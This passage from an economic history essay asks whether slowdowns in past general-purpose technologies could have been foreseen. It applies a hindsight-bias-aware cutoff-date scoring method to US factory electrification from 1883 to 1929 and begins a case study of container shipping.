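# Could the slowdowns of past general-purpose technologies have been foreseen?

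## What it would mean to have foreseen a slowdown

Electric power, container shipping, computing and biotechnology all spread, or produced benefits, more slowly than their promoters expected. Historians and economists have since explained a good deal of the delay, but that doesn't show that people at the time could have given the same explanations before they knew the outcome. If they could have, a careful reader of today's documents might be able to explain in advance what would slow a technology that is still spreading, such as frontier AI.

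It is too easy to conclude that a slowdown was foreseen, because an important new technology attracts thousands of articles, speeches and company reports, and somewhere in them someone has worried about nearly everything. Suppose a hundred commentators each pick three obstacles at random from a list of thirty. On average, ten of them will name any particular obstacle, and the chance that nobody names it is less than 1 in 30,000. A historian who later looks for people who predicted the obstacles that mattered will find about ten for each, even though all hundred were guessing.

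### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads to most sectors (pervasiveness), gets better and cheaper over time (improvement), and makes new products and processes easier to invent in the industries that use it (innovation spawning). Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the idea into growth theory with a paper that they circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. Innovation spawning has the most to do with delay. If much of the benefit comes from what users invent around the technology, it won't arrive until they have invented it. Complementary investment adds to the delay, because a technology may need redesign, training, software or infrastructure before it yields much benefit.

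Electricity and computing appear on almost every list of general-purpose technologies, but containers and biotechnology are harder to place. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of a book by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, the economic historian Mokyr (2006) objected to their counting ships as general-purpose. He argued that a ship produces a single final output, however many uses that output has, whereas electric power is a direct input into making other goods. His reasoning seems to exclude containers too, since they only carry goods. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey have since answered objections of this kind in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, which offers a narrow definition that requires many uses and a broad one that requires only wide use. They prefer the broad one, which admits railways and sailing ships. Containers have a fair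 claim under it, since they set off further technical and organisational changes throughout the freight business, as *Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade* (2013) points out.

The doubt about biotechnology is whether its uses are broad enough. Bekar and colleagues list it among the "emerging" general-purpose technologies. In *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, Feldman and Yoon (2012) studied the patents on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA fragments from different sources, and called the technique a "credible" candidate. But in a table that the National Academies reproduce, the economist Scott Stern classed electricity, information technology and AI as general-purpose technologies, and put the gene-editing tool CRISPR in a separate category for tools that apply to many sectors but have only selective uses within each.

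Whether a technology counts as general-purpose matters little for testing foresight. A case needs only informed people who expected wide use or a large payoff by some date, and results that fell short of their expectations. But the label alone doesn't imply a slowdown. According to Bekar and colleagues, a slowdown was inevitable only in the first generation of formal models after Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, which the modellers designed to produce one. Their counterexample is the laser, which people use everywhere from shops to hospitals to observatories, but which fitted into the existing economy without causing comparable disruption. A forecaster who expected every general-purpose technology to bring a slowdown would have been wrong about lasers, so foresight has to concern the particular obstacles facing a particular technology.

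### Slow adoption and late payoff

A slowdown occurs when a technology spreads, or pays off economically, later than informed promoters expected at the time. This includes both slow adoption, where few people take up the technology, and late payoff, where many take it up fairly quickly but the gains take years to appear, as in the "productivity paradox" of business computing.

Machine tools illustrate the difference between how many firms adopt a technology and how much they use it. Numerically controlled machines, which cut metal by following coded instructions, grew out of a US Air Force research project that John Parsons and engineers at MIT began in 1949. Adoption of the computerised version was slow, at 25 per cent in 1976 and 41 per cent in 1982, according to figures collected in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023). The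 paper also warns that the number of adopting firms overstates a technology's progress. The gains to an industry depend on depth of use, the share of output that firms make with the new equipment, which grows more slowly than the number of adopters. A factory that has bought one computerised lathe but still turns nine-tenths of its parts on the old ones counts as an adopter.

*Diffusion of Containerization* (Rua, 2012) found a similar gap across countries. Container ports spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then fast, while containerised trade grew more slowly and closer to a straight line. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) reports that US firms adopted both electricity and information technology widely, but productivity growth fell at the start of each era.

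A warning about one kind of slowdown does not count as foreseeing the other. Someone who said in 1960 that numerically controlled machines would cost too much for small workshops was talking about adoption, not about what would happen inside the firms that could afford them.

### Four grades of foresight

"They saw it coming" can mean several things, and some are much harder to do than others. The machine-tool case supplies material for an illustration. Cave and colleagues report that the speed at which firms replaced older numerically controlled machines with computerised ones depended on how much more productive the new machines were, on the money sunk in the old ones, and on the cost of buying the new, including retraining and reorganisation. Imagine an engineer writing about this before it happened. The engineer could reach any of four grades:

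1. The obstacle is named. "Firms will have to retrain their machinists."
2. Its mechanism is explained. "A firm pays for the retraining at once and recovers the money only over years, so it will wait until its present machines wear out."
3. It is said to be large enough to cause delay. "For this reason most firms that could profit from the new machines will not have them within ten years."
4. The length of the delay is estimated. "Half of them will have converted in about twenty years."

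Each higher grade gives the writer more ways to be wrong. It is hard to be wrong at grade 1, since nearly every technology requires somebody to learn something. At grade 3 the writer has to weigh the obstacle against everything that offsets it, such as falling prices or rising wages, and can understand the mechanism perfectly but still misjudge that balance. A planner or investor would most like to have a grade 4 forecast. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) includes a technology's rate of diffusion in its definition of technology forecasting, but the committee had to add this to the 1969 definition it adopted.

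A historian who quotes a grade 1 remark as proof that contemporaries understood the delay credits them with grade 3. This mistake is easy to make, and researchers have studied why in experiments.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reports three experiments on how knowing an outcome affects judgement. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One such event was the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had really ended. Each group was given a different ending, so three of the four were told something false. Everyone then estimated how likely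 each ending had been, based on the passage.

Students who weren't told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21.3 and 38.4 per cent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, people who had read a given ending rated it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

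He also asked how relevant each statement in the passage was to the outcome, and these answers bear most directly on how we read old documents. One statement said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who weren't told the outcome rated its relevance at 4.28. Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, writing on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Someone who reads the engineering journals of the 1890s already knowing why factories were slow to electrify is in the same position as the students who were told an outcome.

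Fischhoff concedes that learning an outcome can be a good reason to change one's mind, since a Gurkha victory might teach a reader something true about mountain warfare. His other two experiments tested whether people notice the change. He asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points too likely. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who did not know it, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8, so an instruction to ignore the outcome did very little.

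FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a sizeable average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, may be the same project counted twice, because both added a measure of depressive symptoms and report their results in almost the same words. Fischhoff's paper is therefore weak evidence for any exact figure, but the wider literature is large. The retrospective *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found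 the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. It adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might.

A second problem would remain even if nobody's judgement were biased. People repeat the warnings that came true, so these get into the histories, while warnings of difficulties that never arose are forgotten. Fischhoff cites R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians give prominence to the forces that triumphed and push the losing ones into the background. To anyone who collects old warnings from modern books, contemporaries will therefore seem to have been nearly always right.

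### The cutoff-date method

A reader can avoid both problems by reading contemporary sources before later histories and by counting failures as well as successes. For each case, the reader sets a cutoff date and counts as foresight only what people wrote before it. The reader lists every obstacle named in those sources, including the ones that now look silly, and then uses later histories to list the frictions that did slow the technology down. An obstacle on both lists is a hit, a friction that nobody had named is a miss, and an obstacle that turned out not to matter is a false alarm.

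The cutoff rules out memoirs, even honest ones. In a study that Fischhoff describes, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events on the eve of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. An executive who remembers, thirty years later, always having expected trouble with the unions may well be making the same mistake.

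Choosing the date takes some judgement because, as Bekar and colleagues stress, a general-purpose technology is a body of knowledge that keeps changing, and so it rarely has a single date of arrival. The chosen date should fall after the technology entered commercial use, so that people had some evidence to work from. It should also fall before the delay was common knowledge, because a later writer would be explaining the delay rather than foreseeing it.

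Two ratios summarise the count. Precision is the share of named obstacles that proved to be frictions, and recall is the share of frictions that somebody had named:

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

Suppose a hypothetical source names 8 obstacles, and historians find 10 frictions, 5 of which the source named. The source has 5 hits, 3 false alarms and 5 misses. Its precision is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5 per cent, and its recall is 5 ÷ 10, or 50 per cent.

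Recall and precision have to be judged together, because a writer can achieve full recall by naming every obstacle. The hundred blind commentators at the start have a joint recall of practically 100 per cent. If 10 of the 30 obstacles on their list were real frictions, their precision is one in three, exactly what chance would give. The invented source should also be compared with chance. Someone who drew 8 obstacles at random from the same list would score between two and three hits on average, so the source's five hits out of eight are a respectable result. If 20 of the 30 had been real frictions, random naming would reach a precision of about 67 per cent, and the source's 62.5 per cent would be slightly worse than chance.

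Forecasters can't be blamed for missing some causes of a slowdown. Cave and colleagues describe how, from the mid-1980s, firms replacing their older numerically controlled machines sold them to buyers who wanted something cheap. This second-hand trade slowed the spread of computerised machines. It is hard to imagine anyone predicting that in 1955.

### What the counts cannot show

The numbers are less exact than they look because they depend on how the scorer divides the obstacles. If a scorer splits one of the invented source's hits, "labour", into retraining, wages and union resistance, and splits the matching friction the same way, precision rises to 70 per cent and recall to 58, even though the source shows no more foresight. Differences of ten points between cases therefore mean nothing. The counts also give a passing remark the same weight as a worked-out argument, so each hit needs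 its grade of foresight beside it.

The list of frictions also has weaknesses. Historians, too, know the outcome, and they learn what slowed a technology partly by reading complaints from the time. Where they have relied on the same journals that supply the obstacles, the two lists will agree even without foresight, and recall will be too high. No one can observe how fast the technology would have spread without a given friction. Cave and colleagues make the same point about the effects of general-purpose technologies, which often lack a suitable base case for comparison.

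The choice of cases also tends to favor pessimists. This report examines electric power, containers, computing, biotechnology and driverless cars because each disappointed somebody. A writer who predicted trouble for every new technology might do well on all five and be badly wrong about the laser. Larger studies that scored old forecasts without selecting for delay provide a partial check.

The method's most awkward limit is that it records a false alarm when someone points out an obstacle and others remove it before it slows anything. The National Research Council judges a forecast by whether people made better decisions than they would have made without it, and by that standard the same warning is a success. British electricity supply shows how the score can depend on when the obstacle is removed. In the 1920s the country's power stations ran on 17 different frequencies, as Cave and colleagues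 recount, and local pride and the cost of converting generators stood in the way of a common system. Parliament set up a central board in 1926, the board imposed a single frequency, and the national grid began to operate in 1933. An engineer who had warned in 1920 that incompatible supplies would hold electricity back would score a hit for the following decade. If Parliament had set up the board ten years earlier, the same warning might count as a false alarm. A scorer can check whether anyone acted on each false alarm and separate those cases from the obstacles that never appeared.

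## Factory electrification in the United States, 1883 to 1929

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. By 1929 electric motors made up about 78 per cent of the capacity for driving machines in US factories. The largest gains in productivity came only in the last decade of that period, long after engineers had worked out what motors could do for a factory.

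The cutoff date for this case is about 1905. By then, manufacturers had used electric motors for some twenty years and engineers had publicly debated how best to use them, but steam still drove most machines and nobody could know how long that would last. Devine reconstructed this history from engineering journals and the proceedings of technical societies in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). He quotes the engineers at greater length in an earlier report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982).

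### From one large motor to many small ones

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The shafts and belts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. If a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling, and fire could spread upward through them. Workers in a large plant might have thousands of drip oilers to fill.

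The simplest way to electrify a factory was to replace its engine with a motor and leave everything else unchanged, an arrangement called electric line shaft drive. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, visited a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895 and found motors in the basement, near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. The mill could now draw power from a dam some way upriver, but the old shafts and belts still carried it to the looms.

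In group drive, a factory replaces the long shaft with several short ones and gives each its own motor and set of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting by 1892. The company could stop any section not in use. Short shafts can also point in any direction, which gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a Connecticut factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with belts running from a single engine.

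Unit drive gives every machine its own motor and eliminates the shafting. Factories can then arrange machines in the order of the work. Overhead cranes can reach any part of the floor, roofs can be lighter, and a breakdown stops only one machine. Most of these benefits depend on complementary investment, since a factory gets few of them if it adds motors but leaves its machines in their old rows.

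The methods overlapped for decades. Some firms went straight from steam to unit drive, while a shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

### Rapid adoption and a late payoff

Devine gives the following estimates of the capacity for driving machinery in US manufacturing. The last column is a share of all drive capacity, including water wheels, turbines and internal combustion engines.

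| Year | Steam engines driving machines directly (thousand horsepower) | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | Electric share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 8,022 | 475 | 4.8% |
| 1909 | 12,026 | 4,582 | 24.7% |
| 1919 | 11,491 | 15,612 | 53.1% |
| 1929 | 6,857 | 33,844 | 78.4% |

Factory electrification was hardly slow. Devine calls it perhaps the most rapid and complete change in energy use of the period. But *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the remaking of industry by electric power as "long-delayed". It is referring to the remaking of factories, which capacity figures don't measure.

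The later figures also overstate the progress of electricity. A single motor driving a group of machines (group drive) can be fairly small, because the machines rarely all need full power at once. When each machine has its own motor (unit drive), every motor must be large enough for its machine's peak. By a 1926 estimate, unit drive needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. A workshop that replaced one 10-horsepower motor with individual motors might therefore add 40 to 60 horsepower to the national total without doing any more work by electricity.

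Nobody collected figures on how many factories used each method. Devine infers from textbooks, machine design and the growth of the utilities that unit drive became the most common kind of electric drive only after the First World War. Motor sizes give this some support, since the average capacity of motors running on purchased power fell from 9.3 horsepower in 1919 to 8.2 in 1929 and 7.1 in 1939.

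Output per man-hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year from roughly 1889 to 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year from roughly 1919 to 1953. The change was more sudden than these long-run averages suggest. By the same index, growth was about 5.6 per cent a year in the 1920s and 2.1 per cent from 1929 to 1953. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the next ten years.

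The surge reached nearly every kind of manufacturing. David and Wright found that growth in output relative to combined inputs sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. That suggests a common cause, and electricity is a good candidate because output per unit of capital rose most where electrification had gone furthest. Growth may also have caused some of the electrification, since industries with growing sales built new factories, which were the most likely to be electric.

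### What engineers wrote between 1891 and 1904

In January 1891 Louis Bell compared the costs of steam and electricity in a lecture at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. A steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, while one a hundred times as large might burn 1.5. Bell estimated that, at the common charge of $6 per horsepower per month, a workshop could buy five horsepower of electricity for the wages of the man who tended its steam engine.

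Steam was still cheaper in large factories. Bell thought electricity could compete there too, provided it brought in power from a distant place where power cost less. He named what large factories lacked and explained why they needed it, which is grade 2 on the scale of foresight. He did not say when they would get it.

Later that year H. C. Spaulding, a mechanical engineer, told the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that it should treat the distribution of power inside a factory separately from its transmission to the factory. He said measurements in nine out of ten large plants would reveal how much power went into turning the shafts when no machine was working. He recommended group drive. He also said a printing house could already be equipped without line shafts or belts, and a few years later the US Government Printing Office ran its presses that way. By Devine's account, Spaulding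 saw that the old losses persisted because manufacturers still thought of electricity as a way to bring power to the factory rather than to distribute it inside.

Crocker and two colleagues presented a paper on electric power in factories to the American Institute of Electrical Engineers in 1895. The meeting heard about a test in which a single 3-horsepower motor drove seven lathes and a grindstone. Turning the shafts took between 56 and 88 per cent of the power, depending on how many tools were running. Group drive therefore still had much of the waste that Spaulding had complained about.

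C. E. Emery nevertheless defended group drive in the discussion. He pointed out that groups of machines needed fewer motors with less total power, and that large motors cost less for their size. He thought some tools should have their own motors but called it an "extreme view" that every tool should. The five-to-seven ratio dates from 1926, too late to count as foresight, but Emery had stated the objection behind it thirty years earlier.

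Another speaker, Oberlin Smith, said that until quite recently people had hesitated to install motors because they didn't know whether motors would use more power than shafts. He called that "a point of very little importance" compared with motors' other advantages. One participant in the same discussion expected small electric cranes to transform the handling of materials once the shafting was gone. By 1904 an engineer was calling such cranes an "inestimable boon".

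By 1901, when Crocker returned to the subject at the Franklin Institute, engineers were discussing more specific obstacles. Toolmakers generally did not build their machines to take a motor directly. Utilities were also adopting alternating current as their standard. The motors that ran on it were smaller, cheaper and free of sparks, but their speed depended on the frequency of the supply, which nobody had a practical way to vary. This was a problem for tools such as lathes, which need different speeds for different work. Many engineers thought a variable-speed alternating-current motor would bring them closer to the "ideal workshop", with a motor on every tool.

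In 1904 the Franklin Institute held a discussion on driving each machine tool with its own motor. Several of the largest lathe makers had by then adapted 30 per cent of their product lines for this. F. B. Duncan thought this far too little and said there would be no permanent advance without "a complete re-design of present machine tools with motor operation alone in view". H. B. Emerson argued that the speed problem would shrink by itself, because factories were giving each machine a narrower job and so needed a smaller range of speeds from it. Factories did continue to specialise, and Devine agrees that this weakened the objection to alternating current. G. S. Dunn was confident that individual drive would "soon be adopted for even very small machines".

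### The coal bill and the value of extra output

Manufacturers' early hesitation looks reasonable given how little they stood to save. The Morris Safe Company, which opened an electric plant in 1895, estimated that it used 20 to 25 per cent less coal than its old shop with belts and shafts, and Devine considers that typical of group drive. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. A factory that spent $100,000 a year on production would have had to buy a generator, motors and wiring to save between $100 and $750 a year.

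Even the coal saving was uncertain. At full load, a steam-powered plant with electric group drive lost 25 to 35 per cent of its power between the engine and the machines, while shafts and belts lost at least 30 per cent. Most of the saving came from stopping idle machines. Crocker estimated that even the busiest tools stood still for at least a quarter of the working year, but an owner whose machines ran almost continuously could save little.

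Crocker reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. If materials account for half of the $100,000 total cost and the other half stays fixed, 20 per cent more output raises the total to $110,000 and lowers the cost of each unit by 8.3 per cent. With 30 per cent more output, the cost of each unit falls by 11.5 per cent. If the factory can sell the extra goods, either reduction is more than ten times the largest coal saving.

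Crocker's range may be too high, because he had co-founded the motor manufacturer Crocker-Wheeler, and factory owners whose output had stayed the same were less likely to report it to a technical society. But some of the evidence came from users. The Government Printing Office reported 15 per cent more output from its pressroom, worth $45,000. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts. Even if the true gain was only 5 per cent, the unit cost in the example would fall by more than 2 per cent, about three times the best coal saving.

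The people selling electric motors at first promised savings on coal, which turned out not to be the main benefit. An engineer from Crocker-Wheeler recalled in 1901 that the company had undertaken to save many factories 20 to 60 per cent of their coal. The typical saving was at the bottom of that range, and even a saving of 60 per cent would have cut total costs by less than 2 per cent. Electric drive spread, but cheaper power did not transform industry as hoped. The engineer had noticed the mistake himself, and said that the tremendous demand for electrical equipment came from "indirect savings" that nobody had promised.

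A few buyers had seen this much earlier. In 1893 a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, received three bids for bringing power from a nearby river. Two proposed large motors to turn the mill's line shafts. S. B. Paine of General Electric instead offered seventeen 65-horsepower motors to drive groups of machines. These would hang from the ceiling, which saved floor space, and would keep the air cleaner. The owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive.

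### Old factories and costly power

The economic historian Paul David published the best-known explanation of the delay in 1990. As David and Wright restate it, replacing factories that still worked was largely unprofitable before the 1920s, even though they were designed for steam or water power. An owner who has already paid for a steam-driven factory compares its running costs with the full cost of a new one, so even a factory that is better in every respect may not be worth building until the old one wears out.

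If this is right, manufacturers would have kept their old steam engines but stopped adding new ones. The horsepower figures fit this from 1909 onwards. Over the next ten years, the capacity of steam engines driving machines directly hardly changed, and electric motors supplied all the net growth. In the 1920s manufacturers cut that steam capacity by 40 per cent.

The long life of old equipment can't be the whole explanation for the years between 1899 and 1909, because manufacturers were still buying large numbers of steam engines to do work that electric motors could do. Steam engines driving machines directly gained 4.0 million horsepower in that period, almost as much as the 4.1 million that electric motors gained. Yet Aldrich (1902), in *Electric Transmission of Power for Navy Yards*, reported that electricity was the chief means of distributing power in all but very few new factories,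 mills and shipyards. Perhaps much of the new steam capacity went into extensions of older factories, where another engine or a longer shaft matched the existing equipment. Aldrich may also have been thinking mainly of large modern works.

Factory owners could adopt electric motors without giving up steam. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, mostly by steam. But the full benefits required a different layout, often a different building, and tools that did not need belts. These requirements may also explain why firms did not rush to convert, despite the gains that Crocker reported. The Government Printing Office expected its extra output to pay for all of its electrical equipment within a few years. If every factory could have done as well by adding motors, hardly any old plant would have been worth keeping.

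The price of electricity also slowed electrification. David and Wright report that the transformation sped up only after 1914 to 1917, when utility rates fell substantially in real terms. Steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper to run, and political changes had freed utilities from most municipal regulation, which let holding companies finance regional networks. By 1919, 57 per cent of motor capacity in manufacturing ran on purchased power. Small firms that had rented floor space and shaft power in large buildings could now have their own electricity supply.

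Utilities also offered manufacturers technical help. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend them motors and do the engineering and installation for free. It had good reason to help, since speakers in the 1904 discussion had stressed that converting to unit drive did not automatically raise output. Writing in the 1980s, Devine judged that utilities had less success with firms that already generated their own power, because few manufacturers would write off working equipment. None of the engineers he quotes from before 1905 gave this reluctance as a reason to expect delay.

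### Wages and management in the 1920s

David and Wright think electricity alone cannot account for the productivity surge. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants a year had come to the United States. The First World War cut this off, and Congress restricted immigration in the early 1920s. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, adjusted for inflation, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer.

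They argue that electrified factories made such workers more valuable. Materials moved faster, so a careless worker could disrupt more of the plant, and a worker with a separately powered machine could use more discretion. The boom of the 1920s also gave firms a reason to build new factories, where they could rearrange the machines and the jobs at the same time. Output per worker and output per unit of capital rose together across industries. If expensive labour had simply led firms to buy more machines, we would expect output per unit of capital to fall where output per worker rose.

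British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, and from 1924 to 1937 output per unit of capital rose in every manufacturing group. But annual growth in output relative to combined inputs rose only from 0.6 to 1.9 per cent, compared with more than 5 per cent in the United States in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling and labour management. American employers could recruit high-school graduates who learned new routines quickly, while British apprenticeship was declining and little had replaced it. David and Wright acknowledge that Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of labour.

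Engineers in 1904 could not have foreseen the war or the immigration laws. They might have asked whether cheap labour gave manufacturers a reason to leave their factories as they were, but Devine quotes nobody who did. The engineers concentrated on machines and costs. Harry Jerome's *Mechanization in Industry* (1934), a survey of American manufacturing, lists the "inertia, ignorance, distrust or active hostility" of employers, workers or the public among the possible limits on the use of machines. Jerome was writing about mechanisation in general, so this is not evidence that workers' hostility slowed the adoption of electric motors. The engineers had mentioned only one of the psychological obstacles on his list, the habits of employers.

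### Scoring the engineers

The table scores the obstacles that engineers named before 1905 against the frictions that later historians describe.

| Obstacle or friction | Who named it | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small motors cost more than one large one | Emery, 1895 | 2 | Hit |
| Large factories lack cheap electric power | Bell, 1891 | 2 | Hit |
| Manufacturers treat the motor as a substitute engine | Spaulding, 1891 | 1 | Hit |
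| Alternating-current motors cannot vary their speed | Discussion of 1901 | 2 | Hit, but short-lived |
| Toolmakers design their machines for belts | Duncan, 1904 | 3 | Hit |
| Gains depend on skilled application | Discussion of 1904 | 1 | Hit |
| Motors may take more power than shafts | Doubters whom Smith described, 1895 | 1 | False alarm |
| Sparks from motors may set fire to lint in textile mills | Paine, 1893 | 2 | False alarm, removed by alternating current |
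| Working steam-era factories are not worth replacing | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |
| Local regulation keeps utilities small | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |
| Cheap labour and old methods of management hold back the gains | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |

Six hits, two false alarms and three misses give a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 67 per cent. One of the hits, the speed problem, is doubtful because it held back alternating-current motors for only a few years, and factories could use direct current in the meantime. Counting it as a false alarm lowers both ratios to 62.5 per cent.

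Precision is probably overstated, because a historian explaining how electric drive succeeded has little reason to quote worries that proved mistaken. Recall may be understated for a similar reason. Some factory owner probably told a trade journal before 1905 that his old engine was good enough, and one such letter would change the most important miss to a hit.

The engineers understood the technical obstacles well, and by 1901 they knew that the gains would come from higher output rather than from saving coal. They were much worse at predicting the timing. Most participants in the 1904 debates expected unit drive to take over "eventually", and then only for large tools. They were correct, but they gave no date that could be checked. Only Duncan named an obstacle and said it was serious enough to prevent lasting progress. Dunn came closest to giving a date when he said "soon", but he was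 wrong by a wide margin. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric still found it hard to say which method was better without knowing all the operating conditions. A 1928 textbook described only a "trend" towards machine tools with built-in motors, 24 years after Duncan had asked for them. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) calls this kind of error "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because people see the distant future more clearly than the obstacles just ahead of them.

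Dunn and Duncan spoke in the same discussion, and someone could have combined their remarks into a rough forecast. If a lathe lasts twenty years, factories replace a twentieth of their lathes each year. If the share of new lathes suited to individual motors also rises steadily from 30 per cent in 1904 to 100 per cent in 1924, half of the lathes in use would be suitable by about 1921. If lathes lasted only ten years, the date would be about 1915. Anyone who picks these numbers today knows the outcome, so the 1921 result is less impressive than it looks. But engineers in 1904 knew how long their lathes lasted, and none of the engineers Devine quotes attempted the calculation.

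## Container shipping, 1956 to the 1980s

On 26 April 1956 a crane at Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 aluminium truck bodies onto the deck of an old tanker, which carried them to Houston. Malcom McLean, who had built up a large trucking company but knew nothing about shipping, came up with the idea. The voyage marked the start of containerisation, in which goods stay in the same large metal box as it travels by truck, train and ship. For ten years hardly anyone outside the United States and Australia used containers. They then spread abroad so quickly that they surprised even officials at the port where they had started.

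This case needs two cutoff dates. The first, 1958, is two years after McLean's voyage and tests whether anyone foresaw the slow first decade. The second is the end of 1967, when shipping lines had begun to carry containers across the Atlantic but nobody could know how widely they would be adopted. *Where we have been*, a history that the transport insurer TT Club produced with the consultants McKinsey, reports that containers still carried less than 1 per cent of world trade in 1968.

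### Why a box saves little by itself

A typical ocean-going ship of the 1950s carried around 200,000 separate crates, bags, barrels and bales, known as breakbulk cargo. Dockworkers moved each item from a truck or train into a warehouse, later carried it to the quay and put it on a pallet, and then took it off the pallet in the hold (Levinson, *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time*, 2017). Dockworkers at the destination did the same in reverse. Sending goods across an ocean often cost 15 or even 20 per cent of their value. On long routes a ship could spend up to 60 per cent of the voyage in port, according to maritimes.gr's *Fifty years ago and today in world shipping* (2017).

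A container removes little of this cost if nothing else changes. Kay and Pemberton, two researchers at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, explained why at the end of 1966 in *First Report on Containers*. A shipping company advertised the dates between which a ship would accept cargo, and the ship usually waited until the closing date however quickly dockworkers filled it. Loading containers onto an ordinary ship might therefore save no time, and it also wasted space in the hold.

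Carrying only some of a ship's cargo in containers doesn't help much. Rua quotes an estimate that in the 1950s six gangs of dockworkers needed five days to unload and load a ship with about 10,000 tons of cargo. If half of that cargo had been in containers, and cranes had moved them in a few hours, the gangs would still have needed two and a half days for the other half. By 1974 five container cranes could handle a ship carrying 15,000 tons in less than a day, but only because all the cargo was in containers and the ship had slots to hold them.

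The land side also had to change. Kay and Pemberton estimated that four ships unloading 600 containers each at the same time would send 2,400 containers inland within 48 hours. No port had room to open that many containers on the quay, so the country would need inland depots of 20 to 30 acres with their own railway sidings and customs officers. Documents had to move faster too, because a parcel could not move to the next stage until its papers arrived.

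To benefit fully from electric motors, a manufacturer could make most of the complementary investment in his own factory, but no single firm could do the same for containers. A shipping line that bought the right ships still depended on port authorities for cranes, railways for wagons, governments for customs rules, and unions for permission to use the ships and equipment.

The gains were large where everything did change. At the Newark and Elizabeth terminals in New Jersey, where McLean's company Sea-Land operated, one berth could handle 500,000 long tons of cargo a year. Most ship operators would have been very pleased to average 70,000 to 110,000 long tons a year per berth, even at the most modern conventional piers.

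### The slow first decade

McLean saw some of the obstacles before anyone else because he had to remove them. Levinson writes that suitable containers, cranes and ships did not exist, so McLean hired engineers and naval architects to design them. Federal rules barred trucking companies from owning ships, so in 1955 he sold his profitable trucking business and bought a barely profitable shipping line. Many in the shipping industry thought containers had little potential and that McLean was an outsider who didn't understand their trade.

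Other lines cautiously followed him in the late 1950s and met opposition from the dockworkers' unions, which knew that containers would eliminate thousands of jobs. Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts struck repeatedly before employers and unions agreed, in the early 1960s, on payments for the men whom containers displaced.

Levinson considers incompatible containers the biggest barrier. Each company ordered containers to suit its own business, with its own design for the corner fittings that cranes used to lift them. Sea-Land's containers were 35 feet long, while Matson, which served Hawaii, used 24-foot ones. A factory that packed its goods into one line's container had to wait for space on that line's ships and could send the goods only to ports the line served.

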